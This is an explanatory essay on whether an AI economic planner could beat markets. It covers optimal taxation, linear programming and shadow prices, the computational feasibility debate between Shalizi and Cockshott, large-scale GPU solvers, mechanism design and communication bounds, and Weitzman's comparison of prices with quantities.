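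| Policy | Share of day worked (faster, slower) | Total loaves | Loaves eaten (faster, slower) | Well-being (faster, slower) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 50%, 50% | 20 | 15, 5 | 7.5, 2.5 | 18.8 |
| Lump-sum tax of 10 loaves | 67%, 0% | 20 | 10, 10 | 3.3, 10 | 33.3 |
| Income tax of 50%, shared equally | 39%, 17% | 13.3 | 9.2, 4.2 | 5.6, 3.5 | 19.5 |

The lump-sum tax does not reduce output, because the faster baker keeps every extra loaf. The income tax takes half of each extra loaf, so both bakers work less and output falls by a third. Even the best flat income tax in this example, about 30%, gives a product of only 21.

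Under the lump-sum tax, the faster baker ends up worse off than the slower one, as Mirrlees found for skilled people in the full model. The faster baker therefore has good reason to pretend to be slow, and a government that can't tell the difference can't collect the tax. So Goldstein and Salib's perfect market needs a government that knows each person's ability. Mirrlees treats ideal lump-sum taxation as equivalent to "direction of labour", which means telling people how much to work.

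If an AI knows everybody's ability, it can set the ideal transfers and leave the rest to trade, or direct everything itself, with the same result. Without that knowledge, neither method reaches the ideal. The usual argument for markets is that they work even though nobody has all the information, but they lose that advantage once they depend on ideal transfers.

The loss from relying on income tax may be large. Mirrlees calculated the best income tax for a population with a realistic spread of skills. In his first case, people at the 99th percentile of skill consumed almost four times as much as people at the 10th, while ideal transfers would have given everybody the same. Mirrlees had expected to find that high tax rates were best, but the best rates were roughly 15% to 25% on an extra unit of income. When he assumed much wider differences in skill, the best rates rose to between about 50%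 and 60%. These numbers depend on a simple model in which everybody has the same tastes and nobody works for enjoyment.

Mirrlees also thought that a tax based on hours worked as well as income could avoid the problem and reach the ideal, because the two together reveal how productive a person is. He considered this not fully practical. He also considered intelligence tests, because people might value a high score too much to fake a low one. An AI could estimate ability far better than a tax office can, but people who knew what it was measuring could work slowly while it observed them.

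If AI did nearly all the work, people's hidden abilities would matter less to a planner, because taxing the output of machines would not discourage people from working. Until then, workers' choices still matter. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) models an economy with manual and cognitive workers, physical capital and AI, and finds that a government should start taxing AI when cognitive workers begin to consider switching to manual jobs. Even without work, people's needs would differ. Someone who depends on a ventilator should get more electricity than a neighbour who doesn't, but if anyone who claims to need extra electricity gets it, the neighbour may claim it too.

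### Whether abundance would end the economy

Some writers on AI consider this comparison misguided. They argue that an aligned superintelligence would simply create a world in which people had what they wanted. It could make almost anything in general-purpose factories and learn what people wanted by talking with each of them. It would not need to pay anyone for work or materials, so prices and property would have no purpose unless people valued them for their own sake.

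Other writers reply that some things would remain scarce. Matter and energy are limited, and some people's wants have no limit. Only a few houses can stand on a given stretch of coast. A singer can perform on only so many evenings, and a recording will not satisfy someone who wants to be in the room. Status is scarce however rich a society becomes, because not everybody can be the most admired.

Those who expect the economy to disappear can accept all this and reply that an aligned AI would weigh the competing wants and choose the best compromise. But it would still be allocating scarce resources, and giving the house on the coast to one family would still have an opportunity cost, because another family couldn't have it. They are therefore claiming that planning would work better than trade, which abundance alone doesn't establish.

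Goldstein and Salib are also sceptical of abundance. They argue that people whose wants are nearly satisfied may still prefer a little more of one thing to a little more of another, and that a growing population could keep the amount per person from becoming astronomically large. The first point means that there would still be choices to make, but less would depend on them. If everybody has excellent food and housing, a planner or market that shares out the extras somewhat inefficiently does little harm.

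Abundance might also reduce the gains from trade. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that if all parties want as much of the universe's resources as possible, value each extra unit as much as the last and don't mind waiting, any swap that gave one of them more would give another less. Goldstein and Salib answer that the parties could still gain by specialising, for example if one civilisation studied propulsion while another learned to turn matter into computers. That works if there are several producers with different skills, but not if a single AI makes everything.

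If the AI gave everybody the same amount of land and energy, people with different tastes could still gain from trade. A keen gardener might swap some energy for land with somebody who preferred simulated worlds. An AI that knew their tastes well enough could have given them the right amounts at the start, and then neither would want to swap. So a planner that served people's own wants would lose little by letting them trade, as long as the trades didn't harm anyone else, and it could learn from their swaps where it had misjudged them.

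## Computing a plan for a whole economy

To do better than markets, a planner would first have to work out what to produce and how. The standard tool for this is linear programming, which finds the most valuable combination of activities when each activity uses scarce resources in fixed proportions. Calculating the plan also produces prices, whether or not the planner wants them.

### Bread and cloth

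Take an economy that makes only bread and cloth. A unit of bread is worth 4 and takes 1 hour of labour and 2 units of energy. A unit of cloth is worth 5 and takes 2 hours and 1 unit of energy. There are 100 hours and 110 units of energy. If *b* and *c* are the amounts of bread and cloth, the planner has to make 4*b* + 5*c* as large as possible within two limits:

labour: *b* + 2*c* ≤ 100

energy: 2*b* + *c* ≤ 110

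If the planner makes only bread, the energy runs out at 55 units, worth 220. If it makes only cloth, the labour runs out at 50 units, worth 250. The best plan is 40 units of bread and 30 of cloth, which uses all the labour and energy and is worth 310.

There is a short proof that no plan can be worth more. Double the labour limit and add the energy limit to it:

2 × (*b* + 2*c*) + (2*b* + *c*) ≤ 2 × 100 + 110

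This simplifies to 4*b* + 5*c* ≤ 310, and the left side is the value of the plan.

The multipliers in the proof, 2 for labour and 1 for energy, are the shadow prices. The shadow price of a scarce resource is how much one more unit of it would improve the best attainable result. With 101 hours of labour, the best plan would be 39⅔ bread and 30⅔ cloth, worth 312. With 111 units of energy instead of 110, the best plan would be worth 311.

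Kantorovich called these shadow prices "objectively determined valuations". He was the first person to construct economic plans by linear optimisation, according to *How Feasible are Jack Ma's Proposals for Computerized Planning?* (Cockshott, 2019). Shadow prices let a planner make the comparison that Mises thought impossible. Suppose an engineer proposes a way of baking that takes half an hour and 2.5 units of energy. At the shadow prices it costs 3.5, less than the present method's 4, so the planner should adopt it. A method that takes 2 hours and half a unit of energy costs 4.5, so the planner should reject it. The engineer could do these sums without seeing the rest of the plan.

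An extra hour of labour is worth 2 only while the economy has between 55 and 220 hours. Above 220, energy is the only thing in short supply and more labour adds nothing. The shadow prices also depend on what the planner values, so they are objective only once somebody has said what bread and cloth are worth. If bread were worth 8 instead of 4, the best plan would still be 40 bread and 30 cloth, but the shadow price of labour would fall to about 0.67 and that of energy would rise to about 3.67.

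### Why prices may not be enough

If a baker pays 2 for an hour of labour and 1 for a unit of energy, each unit of bread costs 4 to make, which is exactly what it is worth. The baker therefore makes no profit whether he bakes 0, 40 or 400 units. If labour cost 1.9, he would profit on every unit and want to bake without limit, while at 2.1 he would want to stop. So even with perfect prices, the baker can't work out from them that the plan requires 40 units.

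Lange's board avoided this difficulty in the steel example because costs at each steelworks rose with output, so each price led to a definite quantity. With fixed proportions, a planner has to announce quantities as well as prices, or let bakers respond to orders and stocks. Firms in markets do much the same. In an essay on Soviet planning, *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012), the statistician Cosma Shalizi writes that quantities, especially inventories, can sometimes carry feedback as well as prices can.

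### Balancing a plan

Real producers also use one another's products. The economist Wassily Leontief described these links with the equation

*x* = *Ax* + *d*

Here *x* lists the total output of every good and *d* lists what final users want. *A* is a table with a column for each good, showing how much of every other good it takes to make one unit. The equation means that total output has to cover both what producers use up and what final users receive.

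Suppose a tonne of steel takes half a tonne of coal, a tonne of coal takes a tenth of a tonne of steel, and final users want 150 tonnes of coal and 80 of steel. Producing those amounts takes another 40 tonnes of coal and 15 of steel. Producing that extra coal and steel takes 7.5 more tonnes of coal and 4 of steel, and each further round is smaller. The totals approach 200 tonnes of coal and 100 of steel, which solve the equation.

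In *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* (2020), Samothrakis solved the equation for made-up economies with up to 50,000 industrial goods and 5,000 final goods in less than 20 seconds on a desktop computer.

But Leontief's equation only balances a plan after somebody has decided what final users will get and chosen one method of making each good. Linear programming is harder because it makes those choices. A table also covers only goods and methods that people already know. Samothrakis (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and modern planned economies*, warns that a planner who relied on the 2023 tables until 2030 would end up with a perfect version of the 2023 economy.

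### A thousand years of computing

Shalizi estimated how long it would take to plan the Soviet economy with linear programming. He started from the economist Alec Nove's figure of 12 million identifiably different products in the Soviet Union in 1983. A coat in Smolensk is no use to somebody in Moscow, so a plan must treat the same product in different places as different goods. With a thousand places, a number Shalizi considered very conservative, the plan has 12 billion variables.

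For the best general methods he knew of, the guaranteed number of steps was proportional to

(*m* + *n*)^1.5 × *n*² × log(1/*ε*)

where *n* is the number of variables, *m* the number of limits and *ε* the error the planner will accept. If the limits grow along with the variables, the time grows as *n* to the power 3.5. Doubling the size of the problem then takes about 11 times as long, and a thousandfold increase takes about 30 billion times as long. Shalizi assumed that a computer could solve a problem with 12 million variables in one second, which was generous in 2012. The plan for the whole economy would then take about a thousand years.

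He also ruled out two apparent shortcuts. Accepting a rougher answer saves little time, because the error affects computing time only through its logarithm. Allowing an error of one in a hundred instead of one in a million makes the calculation only three times faster. Calculating only the prices and leaving the rest to firms is just as hard as calculating the whole plan.

### Tables full of zeros

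The computer scientist Paul Cockshott and the economist Allin Cottrell have long argued that such estimates are far too pessimistic. As P2P Foundation's *Labour Algorithms* summarises their case, critics assume "pathologically inefficient" methods. Most products are used directly to make only a few others. Yogurt, for example, is not used to make steel. Most entries in a planner's table are therefore zero, and a good program can skip them.

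Cockshott turned this idea into a program in *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning*. The program first divides the available stocks among industries at random. It then repeatedly moves resources from industries ahead of their targets to those behind, and stops when further moves bring little improvement. For *N* products the time grows roughly as *N* × log *N*, so doubling the number of products slightly more than doubles the time. On a computer that could do fewer than a million operations a second, the program balanced 3,705 industries in just over 320 seconds.

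In a second essay, *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer*, Shalizi (2012) replied that Cockshott had solved an easier problem, because his program takes the desired outputs as given and allows only one way to make each product. In the bread and cloth example, somebody would have to give the program the targets of 40 and 30. Shalizi was right on this main point, and Cockshott states in a footnote that the program assumes a single technology per product. But Shalizi was slightly unfair in describing the program as merely adding up the resources that a plan requires, since it also shares out limited stocks.

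Shalizi's estimate also had a weakness, because his formula gives an upper limit for the worst case, and many large problems have a structure that makes them much easier. *Critique of Engelhardt on planning* (Cottrell 2021) gives an extreme example. The economist Lucas Engelhardt had imagined a planner sharing out 80,000 goods among 6 billion people, and calculated that the best supercomputers of 2013 would need 10^19 years. Cottrell wrote a program that moves each good from people who would benefit less from an extra unit to people who would benefit more. It handled 10,000 goods and 10,000 people in about a minute on one processor core, and he estimated that a supercomputer would solve Engelhardt's full problem in about five minutes.

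That problem is unusually easy, however. The amount of each good is fixed and people's enjoyment of one good doesn't depend on the others, so the planner can share out each good separately. Production can't be planned one good at a time, because bakers and weavers need the same labour. Cottrell himself calls it absurd to suppose that planners could know everybody's preferences in this detail, and wanted only to correct the arithmetic.

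### What solvers could do by 2026

Newer methods have made Shalizi's estimate out of date. In *Distributed Linear Programming on GPU Clusters at Extreme Scale*, Deza, Dey and Van Hentenryck (2026) solved a linear program with 13.6 billion variables in 32 minutes. The program had more variables than Shalizi's Soviet plan, and they solved it on 76 GPUs, the kind of chip companies use to train AI.

Their program improves a plan and a set of prices together, in many small rounds. Applied to bread and cloth, each round has two steps:

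new output = old output + step × (value of the good − cost of its inputs at current prices)

new price = old price + step × (amount of the resource used − amount available)

Neither outputs nor prices may fall below zero. The program also calculates each price change as if the latest change in output had been slightly larger, because otherwise prices and outputs could keep changing in response to each other without settling. This is very close to Lange's trial and error, but it happens inside the computer, so nobody starts building because of a wrong price.

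The number of steps in each round is roughly proportional to the number of nonzero entries in the table. Cockshott and Cottrell were therefore right that the zeros matter, even in the harder problem where the planner also chooses what to make. The largest problem that Deza and colleagues solved has only about three nonzero entries per variable. *Large-Scale Regularized Matching on GPU Clusters* (2026) reports that on one family of problems, doubling the number of nonzero entries made the calculation take 1.9 times as long, not 11 times.

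Accepting an approximate answer also helps, because the planner can stop these methods after any round and check how far its plan could be from the best one. Suppose it has reached 39 bread and 30 cloth, worth 306, with prices of 2.1 for labour and 1 for energy. At these prices, both goods cost at least as much as they are worth, so by the same reasoning as before, no plan can be worth more than 2.1 × 100 + 1 × 110 = 320, and continuing could add at most 14.

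Some of Deza and colleagues' results show that the number of rounds is much less predictable than the computation each one requires. The runs used 8 to 76 GPUs of various kinds, so their times are only roughly comparable.

| Problem | Variables | Rounds | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipping goods from factories to stores | 13.6 billion | 4,600 | 32 minutes |
| Assigning items to places, in simplified form | 2.1 billion | 3,200 | 12 minutes |
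| Predicting clicks from online records | 259 million | 74,600 | 10.4 hours |
| Locating heat sources from temperature readings | 32 million | 935,040 | 8 hours |
| The same, with fewer readings and more sources | 32 million | – | Not solved |

The largest solved problem has more than 400 times as many variables as the unsolved one, so the number of variables is a poor guide to how hard an economic plan would be to compute.

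The largest problem is also easier than its size suggests. It is an invented problem in which 34 goods travel through warehouses to stores, and each good appears to have its own factories, warehouses and stores. If so, it can be split into 34 separate problems of 400 million variables each. Shalizi had accepted that a problem that splits this way would be quick to solve, but denied that an economy would.

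A better test is a problem with 1.2 billion connected variables, about the shortest tour of 100 million stars. By Shalizi's formula and his generous starting point, this problem would take more than three months to solve, but Deza and colleagues' program solved it in ten minutes on eight GPUs. The program also solved a problem with 201 million variables, based on an invented supply chain for a large retailer, in under three minutes on one GPU.

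A full economic plan would be larger. If it distinguished every day of a year as well as every place, Shalizi's 12 billion variables would become more than 4 trillion, about 300 times the largest problem in the table. With 300 times as many chips, a planner might solve it in a similar time, but only if the number of rounds stayed about the same and the chips could exchange results quickly enough. Nobody has tested this on anything like a whole economy. Shalizi joked in 2012 that he would eagerly read a novel in which optimal planning became possible in the early 22nd century, a date that now looks much too late for plans that fit the linear form.

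### The bakery that should open at a loss

Many decisions don't fit the linear form, which assumes that half as much of an activity uses half the resources. For example, digging half a railway tunnel doesn't allow half the trains to run. Large fixed costs also lead to economies of scale, or increasing returns, which complicate both pricing and computation.

Suppose the bakers must use 30 units of energy to heat the ovens before they bake anything. The planner then has to decide whether to open the bakery at all, which it can do by comparing the best plan with the bakery open to the best plan with it closed.

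| Bakery | Bread | Cloth | Total value | Shadow price of labour | Shadow price of energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 0 | 50 | 250 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Open | 20 | 40 | 280 | 2 | 1 |

The bakery should open, because the total rises from 250 to 280. But at the prices that go with the open bakery, it loses 30, because its bread is worth 80 while the labour costs 40 and the energy 70. A manager who followed these prices would close it. Energy would then be plentiful and free, each unit of bread would cost only 2.5 to make, and the manager would want to reopen. No pair of prices leads the manager to open the bakery and bake the right amount.

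A competitive market for bread and cloth would therefore have no equilibrium. Shalizi notes that real markets with increasing returns tend to produce monopolies and outcomes that depend on historical accidents. A planner can avoid the problem by comparing the two totals, as with the smoky factory and the laundry.

The planner's difficulty comes from the number of such choices. With 50 projects that it can only accept or reject, it faces more than a million billion combinations, and each further project doubles the number. Linear programming is fast but doesn't solve such problems directly. INFORMS (2026), a professional society for operations research, says this of the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest tour of a set of places. In the star problem above, linear programming gave only a lower limit on the tour's length, because a linear program can include half a journey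 between two stars.

A planner can still use linear programming when projects can't be built in fractions. If it allows fractions in the calculation, the result is an upper limit on what any real combination of projects could achieve, and it can discard groups of combinations whose limit is below the value of a plan it already has. It might never find the best set of tunnels, factories and power lines, but it could often show that its choice was close to the best. It could also consider linked projects together, such as a mine and the railway that would serve it, whereas separate investors might each wait for the other to build first.

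### Plans for a future nobody knows

A planner also has to make some decisions before it knows how things will turn out. Suppose it decides once a year for ten years, and demand each year may be low, normal or high. There are 3^10, or 59,049, possible histories, and the best response to each may be different. If decisions and changes in demand are monthly instead, the number of possible histories has 58 digits.

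A planner can deal with an uncertain future by preparing for a sample of possible futures, acting on the first part of the plan, and then planning again. Gmeiner and Harper, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Calculation*, describe a planner that updates its decisions this way and looks a fixed distance ahead each time. The right distance depends on the goal, since a planner that looked only one year ahead would never fund research that took ten years. They add that the present is uncertain too, because a planner sees only part of the economy and may need a lot of computing to estimate the rest.

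Samothrakis proposes making a new plan every night from new reports by factories and citizens. In his simulation of an imaginary village, the villagers could consume their output or invest it in tools that would raise later production. When he let part of the village's stocks vanish at random, plans with little investment made the village collapse and never recover. This danger didn't appear without the random losses, so a planner that ignored uncertainty could choose a fragile plan that looked good.

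Investors and firms can't consider every possible future either, but they make many different guesses, so one wrong guess is less likely to affect the whole economy. A planner could copy this by backing several approaches at once, though it would then spend less on the one it thought best.

### Whether markets escape the computation

The difficulty of computing a plan, which some defenders of markets use as an argument against planning, also applies to computing the competitive equilibrium in the welfare theorems. In a comment on Crooked Timber's *Red Plenty Coda* (2012), the economist John Quiggin agreed with Shalizi that computing equilibrium prices is the dual of the planning problem, which means the same problem approached through prices instead of quantities. For some kinds of market, including some where goods can't be divided, computer scientists know of no method that always finds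 equilibrium prices quickly.

Cockshott points out that a market is a physical process, which a computer could in principle simulate. If traders could reliably reach equilibrium in a reasonable time, a fast enough computer with the same information could do so by imitating them. So if finding the equilibrium is too hard for any computer, markets don't reach it either. Having millions of people work at once helps little with a problem whose difficulty doubles with each extra choice.

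People who trade in pairs may get close to an equilibrium much sooner than a planner could calculate one. Shalizi cites a result by the researcher Rob Axtell that the time they need grows only as the square of the size of the economy. In 2012 this was much faster than any central method Shalizi knew of. But the outcome depends on who happens to meet whom, so it may be quite different from the equilibrium a planner would calculate. A planner with the traders' information could also simulate the trades, but it would also have to do the work of collecting that information.

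A stronger claim would be that the planner's problem is undecidable, meaning that no procedure could solve it in every case, however long it ran. *A Formalization of Austrian Economics* (Komendarczyk, Block and colleagues, 2026) translates the basis of Mises's economics into formal logic but leaves a theorem of this kind to future research. Even if the problem is undecidable, a planner might still do well in the cases that arise, just as people solve many travelling salesman problems without a fast general method.

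### An economy full of AIs

In *AIs and Spontaneous Order* (Marginal Revolution, July 2025), the economist Alex Tabarrok gave a different reason why faster computers might not help planners. Firms and households will have AIs too, so an AI that tried to organise the economy would have to anticipate what all the others would do. Tabarrok doesn't expect any AI to be far enough ahead of the rest to manage this. More computing power would then make the economy more complex as well as making planners more capable.

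This could happen with the owners of power plants. Their offers are easy to predict if each owner always asks for the cost of fuel plus 10%. Prediction becomes much harder if each owner has an AI that studies the other owners and adjusts its offers to theirs, because each AI's best offer then depends on what it expects the others to do.

But Tabarrok's argument assumes that many AIs of similar ability act for independent owners. An AI that ran all the power plants would have no rival offers to predict. So the argument works best against a planner who tries to run today's economy from outside while firms keep their own AIs. It is weaker against a planner that has already replaced the firms, though that planner would still face households whose AIs were trying to get more out of it.

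Tabarrok also argues that nobody could organise an economy perfectly, but markets don't do that either. A grid operator can keep the lights on without predicting when each household will boil a kettle, because thousands of small surprises mostly cancel out. They don't cancel out when everybody reacts alike. If most households used copies of the same AI to buy electricity, all of them might switch on their heaters in the same five minutes when power is cheap. More capable AIs could therefore make the economy easier or harder to predict, depending on how similar they are and how closely they watch one another.

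One reply to Tabarrok is that AIs could choose to be predictable. If they all gained from a more stable economy, they might agree to compete only within certain rules. Similar commitments already help in New England, where buyers who purchase power a day ahead give the grid operator time to prepare. AIs might be better than people at making such commitments and checking that others kept them.

But each AI would gain most by being unpredictable while the others were predictable. A power company that knew exactly what its rivals would offer could choose the most profitable hour to claim that a plant had broken down. The AIs that followed the rules would therefore have to be strong enough to punish those that didn't, and they might also punish people, who are less consistent than machines. A group of AIs that could make everyone in the economy behave predictably would also have much of a planner's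 power, even if it set no quantities.

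## How much information an efficient allocation requires

A planner with unlimited computing power still needs information to compute with. Hamilton, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *Computational foundations of the human world*, distinguish where a society's information is held from where it does its computing. In a sealed-bid auction, only the bidders know what the item is worth to them, but a single auctioneer works out who wins. A planner would be in the auctioneer's position for a whole economy. Even if everybody answered its questions honestly, it would still matter how much they had to tell it.

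### Messages and a rule

Segal (2006) notes in *Communication in Economic Mechanisms* that Hayek compared only two ways of using scattered knowledge: the price system and a central board to which everybody reports everything. The American economist Leonid Hurwicz also considered the many possibilities in between. In *The design of resource allocation mechanisms*, Arrow and Hurwicz (2011) treat the economic system as an unknown to solve for, whereas most economists take it as given.

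The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) describes the framework Hurwicz introduced in 1960. People start with information only they have, such as their own tastes. They send messages to one another or to a centre, and a rule fixed in advance turns the messages into an allocation. Hurwicz called any such arrangement a mechanism. Markets and planning offices are both mechanisms, so economists can compare how much communication each needs.

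Segal illustrates this with a single object and two people. Suppose a baker and a butcher want the same spare generator, and each values it at $0, $100, $200 or $300. The planner wants to give it to whoever values it more. If both report their values, they send four bits in total, two each, because identifying one of four values takes two yes-or-no answers.

Two bits are enough for the planner. It first asks the baker whether the generator is worth at least $200. If the baker says no, it asks the butcher whether the generator is worth at least $100. If the baker says yes, it asks the butcher whether it is worth $300. The butcher gets the generator if the butcher says yes, and otherwise the baker gets it. The generator never goes to the person who values it less, even though the planner doesn't learn exactly what it is worth to the baker.

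### The size of a market's message

For a whole economy, economists usually count how many separate numbers the messages contain. In the earlier example, two people trade bread and fuel, and the poorer one starts with half a unit of each. Two numbers are enough to describe the outcome: a unit of fuel costs 1.5 units of bread, and the poorer person ends up with 0.625 units of bread. The other amounts can be calculated from these numbers and the starting goods. The poorer person's original goods are worth 1.25 units of bread, so the remaining 0.625 units buy about 0.42 units of fuel, and the other person has whatever is left.

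With *N* people and *L* goods, the message contains *L* − 1 prices, because one good serves as the unit for measuring the others. It also contains *L* − 1 quantities for everybody except one person. Each person's last quantity follows from their budget, and the last person's quantities follow from the totals. So the number of numbers is

(*L* − 1) + (*N* − 1)(*L* − 1) = *N*(*L* − 1)

An efficient allocation among a million people trading 10,000 goods would require just under 10 billion numbers, or 9,999 per person. Describing their tastes completely would take infinitely many, because the description would have to cover every possible combination of quantities of those goods.

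In the 1970s, Hurwicz and the team of Kenneth Mount and Stanley Reiter showed that no mechanism can reach efficient allocations in such economies using fewer numbers than competitive prices require. Nisan and Segal (2006) summarise this work in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, along with James Jordan's 1982 proof that competitive prices are the only mechanism that achieves this minimum while leaving nobody worse off than they started.

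The bread and fuel economy shows why a mechanism can't use fewer numbers. If people always spend fixed shares of their income on each good, it takes *L* − 1 shares to describe one person's tastes and *N*(*L* − 1) to describe everybody's. A mechanism with fewer numbers would sometimes have to use the same message, and therefore choose the same allocation, for different tastes. Suppose it did so whether the richer person spent half or two thirds of their income on bread. At an efficient allocation, both people must be willing to give up the same amount of bread for a little more fuel, since otherwise they could both gain by trading. The richer person would give up less bread in the two-thirds case, while the poorer person would give up the same amount in both, so the allocation can't be efficient in both cases. If both people's tastes differ, the same argument works by changing one person's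 at a time.

This argument assumes that nobody can encode two numbers as one. A sender could otherwise combine 0.19 and 0.99 into 0.1999 by alternating their digits. But a tiny error that turned 0.1999 into 0.2000 would change the second number from 0.99 to 0. The original proofs rule out such codes by requiring a form of continuity.

The result also requires divisible goods, settled initial ownership, and smooth, convex tastes, which roughly means that people prefer mixtures to extremes. It excludes mechanisms that give everything to one person, which would be efficient and need no messages. *The Unique Informational Efficiency of the Competitive Mechanism* (2004) extends the result from pure exchange to economies with production, as long as there are no economies of scale.

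A more important limitation is that the count covers only checking an allocation, not finding one. Segal imagines an all-knowing outsider who announces the prices and quantities, and each person only has to accept or refuse. Real markets have no such outsider. Lange's board needed several rounds to find the price of steel, and there is no general guarantee that a few rounds will be enough. So the result sets a minimum amount of information for every mechanism but doesn't show that real markets come close to it.

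Planners can reach the same minimum. Chander (1983), in *On the Informational Size of Message Spaces for Efficient Resource Allocation*, studied a procedure based on the economist Fred Taylor's ideas for a socialist economy. He found that no procedure with similar properties could use fewer numbers.

A planner needs more information if the allocation must be fair as well as efficient. Economists usually call an allocation fair if it is efficient and nobody would prefer someone else's share. *A Unique Informationally Efficient and Decentralized Mechanism with Fair Outcomes* (Kirman and Calsamiglia, 1993) shows that fair allocations take at least *N* × *L* numbers, one more per person than efficiency alone requires. In the bread and fuel economy, that means four numbers instead of two.

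### Why the planner ends up with prices

These theorems left open whether a different kind of procedure could do without prices, especially when goods can't be divided. Nisan and Segal ruled this out by proving that any procedure that always finds the most valuable allocation also reveals supporting prices, at which everyone would choose what they are given. Their proof assumes that people are honest, so prices are needed even when honesty doesn't have to be rewarded.

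The planner who gave away the generator never mentioned a price, but its two questions always reveal one.

| Value to the baker | Value to the butcher | Who gets the generator | Supporting price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 or $100 | $0 | Baker | $0 |
| $0 or $100 | $100 or more | Butcher | $100 |
| $200 or $300 | $200 or less | Baker | $200 |
| $200 or $300 | $300 | Butcher | $300 |

If the baker answers no and the butcher answers yes, the generator is worth at most $100 to the baker and at least $100 to the butcher. At a price of $100, the butcher would be willing to buy it and the baker to go without it.

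Any other correct procedure would reveal a price for the same reason. When the planner gives the generator to the butcher, the most it could be worth to the baker, given what the planner has learned, can't be more than the least it could be worth to the butcher. Otherwise, the planner might be giving it to the wrong person. Any figure between these two values is a supporting price. When both people value the generator at $200, only a price of $200 works, and the same is true of the other three values. The planner therefore has to tell four prices apart, which takes two bits.

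Mises was therefore right that a planner needs something like prices, but wrong that it needs owners who trade. The planner can record the price of a generator without anybody buying or selling one. It could use that price much as it would use a shadow price from its own calculations, for example to judge whether to make another generator.

Efficiency here means the greatest total value in money, so it favours the wants of richer people, as in the example of the home and the swimming pool. Prices also reveal too little for some other goals. Segal considers a planner that wants both people to gain equally, so whoever gets the object must pay the other person half of its value to the recipient. With a supporting price of $100, the generator might be worth $100, $200 or $300 to the butcher, so the planner can't tell whether the butcher owes the baker $50, $100 or $150. Markets need so little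 information partly because they don't have to equalise gains or meet similar goals.

### Goods that people want in combination

One price per good may not be enough when the value of a good depends on what else a person has. A smelter might need electricity for six hours in a row and have no use for only three. To describe its needs fully, its owner might have to value every combination of hours in a day, of which there are 2^24 − 1, or nearly 16.8 million. With 30 items, there are more than a billion combinations.

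Nisan and Segal proved that any procedure guaranteed to divide *L* items efficiently between two people must, in the worst case, reveal a price for each of the 2^*L* − 1 combinations of items. That is as much information as a complete description of one person's preferences.

Accepting a worse allocation doesn't necessarily help either. With two bidders, a planner can guarantee at least half the greatest possible value by giving everything to the higher bidder. But with 40 items, guaranteeing any more than half might require the bidders to send about 138 billion bits. Nisan and Segal calculated that this would take a typist 164 years.

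An AI could receive those bits in a little over two minutes over a billion-bit-per-second connection. But by the same formula, 60 items would take almost four years, and 100 items would take more than three trillion years. Faster communication therefore lets an AI handle only a few dozen more items.

Nisan and Segal considered communication a bigger practical obstacle than computation. By 2006, programs that already had the bids could find the best division of hundreds of items, but simulations that included the communication had handled at most about a dozen.

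The theorem applies to every procedure, so markets face the same obstacle. A market with one price per item needs few messages, but it may have no equilibrium when people want combinations of items. Both traders and a planner may still reach a reasonable outcome.

Some kinds of preferences make the problem much easier. If a higher price for one item never makes anybody want less of another, one price per item is enough. If the items are identical, exact efficiency still takes *L* numbers in the worst case, but the number of bits needed for a good approximation grows only with the logarithm of *L*. If items are worth less to people the more they already have, finding the exact optimum may again take an enormous number of messages. But a planner can guarantee at least half the greatest possible value with only *N* × *L* numbers by giving each item in turn to whoever would gain most from it.

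### What the planner already knows

These bounds apply to a planner that has to learn people's preferences from their messages. If it already knows that the generator is worth $200 to the baker, it needs only one answer from the butcher, and if it knows both values, it doesn't need to ask either of them.

Partial knowledge can greatly reduce the information an AI still needs. If an AI learns from a smelter's past operations that the smelter needs one unbroken run of at least six hours, the number of possible combinations of hours falls from 16.8 million to 190. The worst case for bundles is therefore a weaker argument against an AI that can observe or predict what people want, though its predictions might be wrong.

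Nisan and Segal's theorem shows that any procedure for learning enough from people to find an efficient allocation must reveal prices. It doesn't show that every planner must use prices, because, as Segal points out, a planner with complete knowledge could impose an efficient allocation directly.

A planner may also need fewer messages when it deals with many firms at once. *Efficiency of Resource Allocation by Uninformed Demand*, by Groves and Hart, models a large number of firms working as a team with a resource allocator. Each firm sends one request based only on its own information, and the allocator fills requests until nothing is left, without anyone announcing a price. If the firms calculate their requests in the right way, output per firm approaches the best achievable with full information as the number of firms grows. But this result concerns average output per firm, so a particular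 hospital could still go without if its request arrives after the resources have run out.

Asking fewer questions can also save people the work of figuring out the answers. A factory manager may have to redo the week's schedule to find out what an extra hour of electricity is worth. *Game Forms with Minimal Message Spaces* (Reiter and Reichelstein, 1988) found that messages generally have to contain more numbers if people might lie.

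### Ordering quantities or setting prices

Suppose the planner has learned as much as it can and is still unsure what production will cost. It can order a quantity, or announce a price and let producers decide how much to make. If it knew all the costs and benefits, either instruction could lead to the same output. Weitzman (1974), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, asked which is better when costs may turn out differently and the planner can't change its instruction immediately. His answer is approximately

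advantage of prices = σ² × (*C*″ + *B*″) / (2 × *C*″²)

*C*″ is how much marginal cost, the cost of an extra unit, rises as output increases by one. *B*″ is the corresponding change in marginal benefit, and it is negative because each extra unit is worth less than the last. The variance σ² is the average squared error in the planner's estimate of marginal cost. Prices are better than quantities if marginal cost rises faster than marginal benefit falls, and worse if it rises more slowly.

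For example, suppose that at the planned output an extra unit is worth $100 and is equally likely to cost $80 or $120 to make. Each further unit costs $2 more than the one before. If the planner sets a price of $100, the producer will make ten units more than planned when costs are low and ten fewer when they are high. If every unit were worth $100, setting this price would yield $100 more value than ordering the planned output. But units are worth less as output grows, so the variation in output reduces this gain.

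| Good | Fall in marginal benefit per unit | Gain from flexibility | Loss from varying output | Better instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal that is easy to import or export | $0.50 | $100 | $25 | Price, by $75 |
| Specialised ball bearings | $10 | $100 | $500 | Quantity, by $400 |

Weitzman contrasted coal with ball bearings. If a country can buy and sell coal abroad at nearly the same price, it hardly matters whether its own mines produce slightly more or less. But if a factory runs short of ball bearings, other parts and machines stand idle along the production line, while any surplus just sits in storage. Weitzman thought setting quantities generally worked better than setting prices where production needs close coordination. He did not think this argument applied to food crops, which go more or less directly to consumers.

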